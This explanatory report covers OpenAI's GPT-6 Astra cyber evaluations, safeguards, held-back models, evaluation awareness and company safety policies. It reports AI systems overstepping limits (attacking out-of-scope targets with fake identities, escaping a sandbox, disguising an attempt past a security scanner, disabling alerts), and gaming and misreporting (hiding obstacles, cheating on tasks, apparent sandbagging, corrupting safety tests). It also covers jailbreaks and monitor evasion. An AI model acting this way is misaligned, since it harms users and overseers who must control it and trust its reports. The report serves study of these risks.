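In the first experiment, Astra took 29 hours to build an attack on a browser. Opening a web page was enough to let the model run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

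Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. The benchmark's software flaws are old, and Astra's training data seems to have included information about some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it recalled from the following year. The scoring is also generous, because a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts runs the attacker's code. Anthropic reported an average number of flags for Mythos 5.1, so the two companies' results are not comparable.

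To get around the memory problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The other tests compared the two models as follows:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets resembling software in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
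| SRE-Bench: analysing 262 compiled programs without source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attacks, solved at least once | 9 | 6 |

Irregular, an outside security lab, ran the last two, and its results complicate the rating. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

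The Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes full success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests ran without internet access, so weaker elicitation may explain part of the difference. OpenAI was still generalising from a small number of successes. Erring towards the higher rating was sensible, since test results are lower bounds and an unnecessary Critical rating mainly means extra safeguards for the company. But OpenAI presented the rating as established, whereas it had presented ChatGPT agent's High rating in biology as a precaution.

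Astra's biology results show how much the choice of score can matter. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, based partly on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the 80% expert mark, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two, so the unadjusted score alone is not enough to conclude that Astra was below the expert mark.

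### The safeguards and the decision to release

The public version of Astra has several layers of protection against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Classifiers then scan the conversation and pass anything suspicious to a second model, which can block the answer. OpenAI also watches for patterns of misuse across an account and makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

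These layers make a large difference for ordinary requests. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for approved defenders. These figures don't cover attempts to get past the safeguards.

OpenAI's headline result was that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. An automated attacker had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which put Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts also came from an attacker that OpenAI had used to generate training data for Astra. But the test left out the classifiers, so the 8.5% of jailbreaks that worked on the model would not necessarily work on the public product.

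OpenAI got more useful evidence by testing the whole system on the ExploitBench tasks with known jailbreaks. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit. Astra scores 100% on the same benchmark with looser safeguards, so a lack of ability cannot explain the failures. Few developers have published such a direct comparison of one model on the same dangerous task under different safeguards.

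The result covers only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about. When OpenAI searched for new ones, it found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. The search used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours on a single A100 processor, with access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules, which an outsider would not have. But each new jailbreak shows that the earlier tests had missed something, and OpenAI does not report how quickly the rate of discovery was falling.

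Four private firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block and leave the model capable enough to carry it out. These conditions are reasonable, because a jailbreak that makes Astra produce nonsense does little harm, but the firms may have found lesser bypasses that did not meet them. Outsiders don't know how many hours the firms spent, so they cannot compare this result with the UK testers' few hours on Fable 5.

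Together, the jailbreak tests gave OpenAI a fair case for releasing a restricted Astra, but less basis for deciding when to end the restriction. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and promised wider access through more precise safeguards and stronger verification of users. It did not set a rate of jailbreaks or false positives at which it would widen access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review, while exploit creation remained blocked "for now".

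OpenAI warned that false alarms could slow or stop work unrelated to hacking, especially long tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run through the API are stopped.

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon more broadly, withholding it from the public on 30 September over safety concerns, Digital Journal reported. Google could justify withholding the whole model if its filters were too weak to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

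### Whether OpenAI followed its policy for Critical models

In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Whether it kept that promise depends on when the promise took effect.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its large frontier training run. Four days later, in a single post, it declared Astra Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

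OpenAI never had to halt if the duty to do so began with the formal rating, because it had judged the safeguards sufficient by the time it rated the model. But if the duty began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the rating, continuing smaller-scale work looks like a breach unless OpenAI had already settled on adequate safeguards. The second reading better fits the purpose of the rule and OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent, which got the protections of a High model before anyone had proved that it needed them.

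OpenAI took substantial precautions in August, such as restricting internal use of the model before giving more staff access. But it did not publish a general standard for Critical safeguards that outsiders could have compared with those precautions.

The release followed the prescribed steps more clearly, from the internal Safeguards Report to the leadership's decision. The system card contains a public summary of the report.

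### The UK test without cyber classifiers

OpenAI's safeguards also had to address harm that no user had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen such behaviour from earlier models. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

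AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI considers this a possible cause of the incident.

AISI turned the incident into a repeatable test for Astra. It gave the model a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts appeared to have failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code and offered it to a simulated open-source project outside the scope of the task. It also created fake identities and made honest contributions first to win the developers' trust.

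In September 2026 The Next Web reported AISI's results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs), when the instructions did not mention internet access. The two Astra rates evidently come from different runs or counting methods, so they should not be averaged.

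The system card also reports that when AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. The clearer instruction therefore prevented nearly all of the attacks without any change to the model or its filters. AISI found that Astra often considered the limits of its task before going beyond them. In 81% of cases it tried to ask the user for permission, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

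These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planted a vulnerable service near some nearly impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. On its own, this result would suggest that Astra respects the limits of its task far better than Sol, but AISI's comparison indicates the opposite. The difference suggests that a model's conduct depends heavily on its situation, and that zero failures in one scenario is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. A week after release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card.

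Astra may also have attacked because it realised that the targets were fake. It often considered this possibility and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, AISI's rates overstate the danger. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so Astra's belief that its targets were fake is only slightly reassuring. AISI was running further experiments to find out how much this belief affected Astra's behaviour.

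The test does not directly estimate how often such an attack would succeed against the public product. The public version has the cyber classifiers that AISI removed, as well as a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. Most users also never set it impossible hacking tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted service and hide what it was doing, a monitor with access to everything caught every successful attack.

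However, that monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra can do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation, and OpenAI does not apply it to one of its APIs at all. The system card does not report results for AISI's scenario with the safeguards switched on, which would best show how much they help.

The test is most relevant to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as offering GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. If Blue works the same way for Astra, its users have a set-up close to AISI's, and security testing is their job. Vetting reduces the chance of misuse, but it doesn't stop Astra from going beyond an honest user's instructions. Users can lower that risk by stating clearly what is off limits and cutting off unnecessary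 internet access.

The browser and operating-system experiments are more important than AISI's findings for assessing the risk if someone stole Astra's weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and direct it to attack. AISI's findings add only that the stolen model might also attack targets the thief had not chosen.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the wider circle of users

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to some customers of Daybreak Red, a more restricted tier for work such as penetration testing. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using it.

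Test results for the predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had shown why a separate model was necessary. The test covered requests such as chaining exploits together and bypassing logins. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 3.5% through Blue.

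So loosening the outer filters restores much of a model's exploit writing but very little of the most advanced work. Most likely, the model's own training makes it refuse the rest, and OpenAI has to retrain it to remove those refusals. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) gives the new model's completion rates, which can be compared with OpenAI's figures for Astra. The categories look similar, though OpenAI may have changed the tests between September and November.

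| Type of request | Astra, standard safeguards | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building exploits | 2.4% | 92% | 96% |
| Red-teaming (authorised practice attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% | 97% |

The new model is also more capable than Astra. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, it scored 48.5% and Astra scored 42.4%. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says the new model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Two months of further work therefore brought out more ability than the September tests measured. The rating could not reflect this because Astra was already at the highest level.

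OpenAI used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. International Business Times Australia reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were new, while Newsbricks describes all 948 as coming from a set of known flaws. The results came from OpenAI, and independent checks were still limited.

By November, the rating was unchanged, approved customers met fewer refusals, and more of them were getting access. The main safety evidence came from tests of whether the model stayed within set limits. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded them in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With those instructions, it never did. This is encouraging given what AISI had found in Astra, but OpenAI had trained the model partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, so it may do worse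 in situations that resemble the breach less.

At a rate of 0.07%, a security team that ran 1,000 independent tasks would have about a 50% chance of at least one breach of its limits, so OpenAI's safety instructions and monitoring still matter. The company also checks that the model's actions match the customer's authorisation, blocks some requests that could severely damage essential services, and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks. These measures guard against dishonest customers and stolen accounts, which the 0.07% figure does not cover. OpenAI published no comparable success rate for them.

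Some security researchers wanted the restrictions loosened further. According to The Vanguard USA, they told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI could test this claim by giving the best of those models the requests that Blue refuses and counting how many it completes.

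## OpenAI models held back for their behaviour

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities mainly guard against what people might ask the model to do. In 2026 OpenAI also held back two models because they tended to go beyond their instructions. It suspended internal use of a model built for very long tasks, then restored it with closer monitoring. Later it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidence that such a tendency has gone is harder to interpret than a capability score.

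### What a better score means after retraining

One success in a capability test proves that a model can do a task, whereas a behaviour test measures how often a model does something it could have avoided. That rate depends on the situations the testers choose. Scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour can overstate how often it happens in ordinary work, and they can miss it in situations nobody thought to test.

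A model that behaves better after retraining usually still has the ability to behave badly. Developers want to keep much of that ability, because the persistence that leads a model to look for ways around a security barrier also helps it solve hard problems. Retraining could produce the same improved score by teaching the model to respect limits in general, to avoid only the particular failures its developers had found, or to behave well only when it recognises a test.

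GPT-6 Astra did not misbehave in OpenAI's imitation of the Hugging Face breach, but it did in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI amended the model's system card to clarify which behaviour tests it had built after training, and how the imitation related to training and to the breach. These details matter because a good score is more convincing when the model has not trained on anything similar to the test.

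### The pause in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught.

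In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. A half-hour test of the new model would have ended before the breach.

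In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised its next one. Its comments to the user and its written reasoning openly described this. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step in an unacceptable sequence could look acceptable.

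OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user can then inspect what happened and resume the work if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. Some of the missed actions look minor mainly because they failed. The model tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' machines. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated severity by outcome, the rating is a poor measure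 of the model's tendency to misbehave, since the same action might succeed next time.

OpenAI does not give the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions that the monitor caught. If there were 20 replays and no serious failure got through, the true rate of such failures could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The replays also did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, and a replay in which the model behaves well does not test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour.

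This was still reasonable evidence for OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI restored only limited access, under a monitor, and could withdraw it within minutes. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI knew of no serious circumvention in that time. That record covers only use under the monitor. The Hugging Face breach happened the same month, during testing, and involved a model that OpenAI was not monitoring in this way.

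### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Jain's statement as NPR quotes it includes no score, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

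OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later and had not reduced its capability to make it safer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. If OpenAI had been restricting models because of their capability, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been harder to release than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model gets around explicit refusals, takes destructive actions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Other tests cover "blocker deception", in which a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task.

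According to the summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading, and the challenge to grow, as models improve.

These results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the model already on sale, so they can show that the new release was not much worse than the old one, which is relevant to customers choosing between the two. They don't show whether OpenAI fixed the problem that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra back, because they don't include that model. OpenAI also never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a different model instead, whereas in the summer it had changed the original model and put it back into use.

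A behaviour score can improve quickly, as a smaller correction before the launch shows. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had tested ChatGPT agent, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the outer biology filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, although earlier pre-release models had refused them more often. After SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test.

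The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was never exposed to this gap. By the second test, however, OpenAI knew which test its model had failed. A perfect score on that test shows that OpenAI fixed the reported fault, but SecureBio would need new questions that OpenAI did not know about to find out whether the fix carried over to other dangerous requests.

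### OpenAI's statement of 18 November

The day after the release, OpenAI explained how it decides when to pause training and hold models back. It cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now prepares safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

An OpenAI model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

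OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find weaknesses first. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour.

This helps explain why the two models needed different evidence. A few employees could safely use a somewhat unreliable model if a monitor watched every session and someone could stop the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant for the public, whose tasks and computers OpenAI does not control, so a rate of misbehaviour that is acceptable in monitored internal use could be too high for a public release.

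Deciding what is "sufficient" is still a judgement, however. The pause in training that OpenAI had announced in September had a similarly open condition. NPR reported that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To meet that condition, OpenAI would have to improve the protections around a model but would not have to change how the model behaves.

### Models that recognise a test

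A behaviour score is useful only if the model would act the same way outside the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a score. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $r_a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $r_u$ its rate in the others. The test measures

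$$r = a\,r_a + (1-a)\,r_u$$

In real use, the model misbehaves at a rate close to $r_u$, provided it rarely mistakes real work for a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is about 4.0%, so the model seems to have improved by about a fifth although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.5%.

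So the rise that Apollo and OpenAI observed could explain a modest improvement but not a large one. A model may also recognise tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, in which case the true value of $a$ is higher than the reasoning indicates.

Tests can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is in real use. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded, which the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is watching. The company suggests that the model's idea of what a test is for explains part of the gap. For instance, a model might treat an obstacle in a test as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

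The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models. A ranking is enough to support a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as well behaved as GPT-6 Astra. But a developer deciding whether either is safe enough for a given use needs to know the actual rate of misbehaviour, and evaluation awareness distorts the tests' estimate of that rate.

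Awareness seems to be increasing. In the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes a chart from OpenAI's December post in which newer and more powerful models were more aware on every test shown. These comparisons come from different tests than the 2025 figures, so they can't be combined with those figures into one trend.

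Tests built from real work can be harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way on coding tasks from its own employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in 0.25% of the tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 such tasks could expect about 25 incidents.

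The method relies on another language model to simulate replies from the computer systems involved, and mistakes in those replies can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI therefore also monitors models doing real work inside the company, where rare failures may take a long time to appear. To look for rare failures, it gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to vary the circumstances until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user.

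Monitoring is the other main defence, and it depends partly on models writing down their real reasons. In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI noted that such findings for GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. They therefore show an ability to evade monitors rather than a tendency to do so. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The ability still matters because a developer can't use a clean monitoring record to rule out a tendency that the monitor might miss.

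Deliberate underperformance creates the same difficulty for capability scores. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found mixed changes. thezvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. Differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement, and he offers no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. OpenAI still rated the model High in biology, so the lower scores did not lead it to relax any safeguards.

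### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's behaviour can make its capabilities impossible to measure even when it isn't hiding anything. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol broke the rules or used loopholes so often that its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. The estimates come from *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). The last column shows why the scoring matters, using an invented case in which a model makes ten attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in three and cheating to produce the required output in four.

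| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon | Success rate in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 3 of 10 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 3 of 6 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | 7 of 10 |

Excluding the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Results above 270 hours are far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

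The usual rule makes sense for measuring what a model can do without cheating. It put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. But a cheating attempt doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating. If a developer treated 11.3 hours as Sol's full ability, the model's cheating would help keep it below a capability threshold. Retraining it not to cheat could then raise the score without giving it any new ability.

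Counting the cheating as success has the opposite fault, since finding a loophole in a coding task is different from completing it. Finding loopholes may be a useful skill for an attacker, but a separate security test would measure that skill better. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research work, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR trusted none of the three numbers, so it must have based that conclusion on other evidence.

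### Employees' doubts and the limits of confinement

By late November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that better tests or more training would be enough. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They also said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

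The number of sources makes it likely that the concern is real and fairly widespread, but it is much weaker evidence about how the models behave. Axios names none of the sources and publishes no test data, so readers can't tell how often a model escaped control, under what conditions, or whether several people were describing the same incident. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, but they may have seen results the companies have not published.

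The companies confirmed less than the sources alleged. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the start of one model's training to improve security. Exame (2026) reports that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. The unreleased models under discussion did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

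One proposal in the Axios report is to keep the most capable models inside the companies that built them. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports the objection, because the public could not use the model responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general calls the breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Those are allegations in a lawsuit, but if even a few of the incidents involved unreleased models, withholding a model leaves part of the danger in place.

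Confining a model keeps it away from criminals and careless customers, and reduces the number of tasks in which something can go wrong. It also lets the developer monitor every session and shut the model down without disrupting anyone else's business. These are good reasons to confine a model while its developer studies a problem, as OpenAI did in the summer.

But a model used only internally may do more harm each time it misbehaves. OpenAI's researchers give models substantial access to computing power and internal systems. In one case the company disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. If internal use accounts for 1% of a model's potential tasks, but the average failure there does 100 times as much damage, the expected harm from internal use is about the same as from all the outside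 use that confinement prevents.

Some of the harm could also spread outside the company later. The GPT-6.2 system card describes a model that corrupts the code or results of safety tests while doing research. If nobody notices, the developer could release a later model based on false evidence, even though the model that corrupted the tests was never released.

It is also unclear what could end the restriction on a model kept internal indefinitely. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them. If that is already true of a model, a good score on a behaviour test is hardly evidence of how it will behave, and more such tests won't help. The developer would need evidence that is harder for the model to influence, such as containment that holds whatever the model tries, or an understanding of its internal workings.

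On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to look for some of this evidence. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

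This addresses the employees' concerns better than another set of scores for a finished product would. But the assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised outsiders in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

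Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI to confirm anything it learns from employees unless it can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Until it does, the people Axios interviewed could know about a failure that the assessors have no way to learn about.

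## Written standards for lifting restrictions

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards. A written rule could make such decisions easier to predict and challenge. It would have to specify what evidence ends a restriction, who must produce that evidence, who decides, when someone reviews the decision, and what would bring the restriction back.

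Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, revises the policy the company rewrote in February. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and applies alongside the Preparedness Framework. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to restrict a model. California's government proposed its own emergency power in November.

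| Rule | Evidence that ends a restriction | Who produces it | Who decides | When someone reviews it | What brings the restriction back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | For a delay, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loss of a significant lead; for biology safeguards on a model over the threshold, none | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Every 3–6 months, in a Risk Report | Nothing automatic |
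| OpenAI's framework | Added safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk" | OpenAI, with outside experts if it chooses | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Every six months for the most capable models | Grounds to think the risk is no longer acceptable lead to a new assessment |
| EU AI Act, Commission measures | None stated | Not stated | The Commission | No date set | A new Commission measure |
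| California's proposal | The imminent danger has passed | Licensed verifiers supply findings to the state | State officials, subject to the courts | The state investigates after each order | Compelling evidence of another imminent threat |

### Anthropic's two ways out of a delay

Anthropic used to have a more definite rule. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds. It also allowed deployment of a model over a threshold if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. The policy therefore set out how a model that was being held back could be released.

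The February rewrite made Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

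This delay can therefore end without any new evidence about the model. The argument about substitutes that Anthropic made for Claude Fable 5 gives some support for ending it this way. But the clause depends only on whether Anthropic is still well ahead. A rival could catch up by building a model that it keeps private, and the promise would lapse even though no attacker had gained anything.

The promise is also easier to end than to trigger, because it applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of its lead but ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has one.

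Anthropic's second promise is to delay until its own protections are at least as good as its competitors', if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In the policy, Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

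Critics saw the change as a retreat. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the loss of unilateral commitments. The old promise was clearer, but it might not have held, because Anthropic could rewrite it and did.

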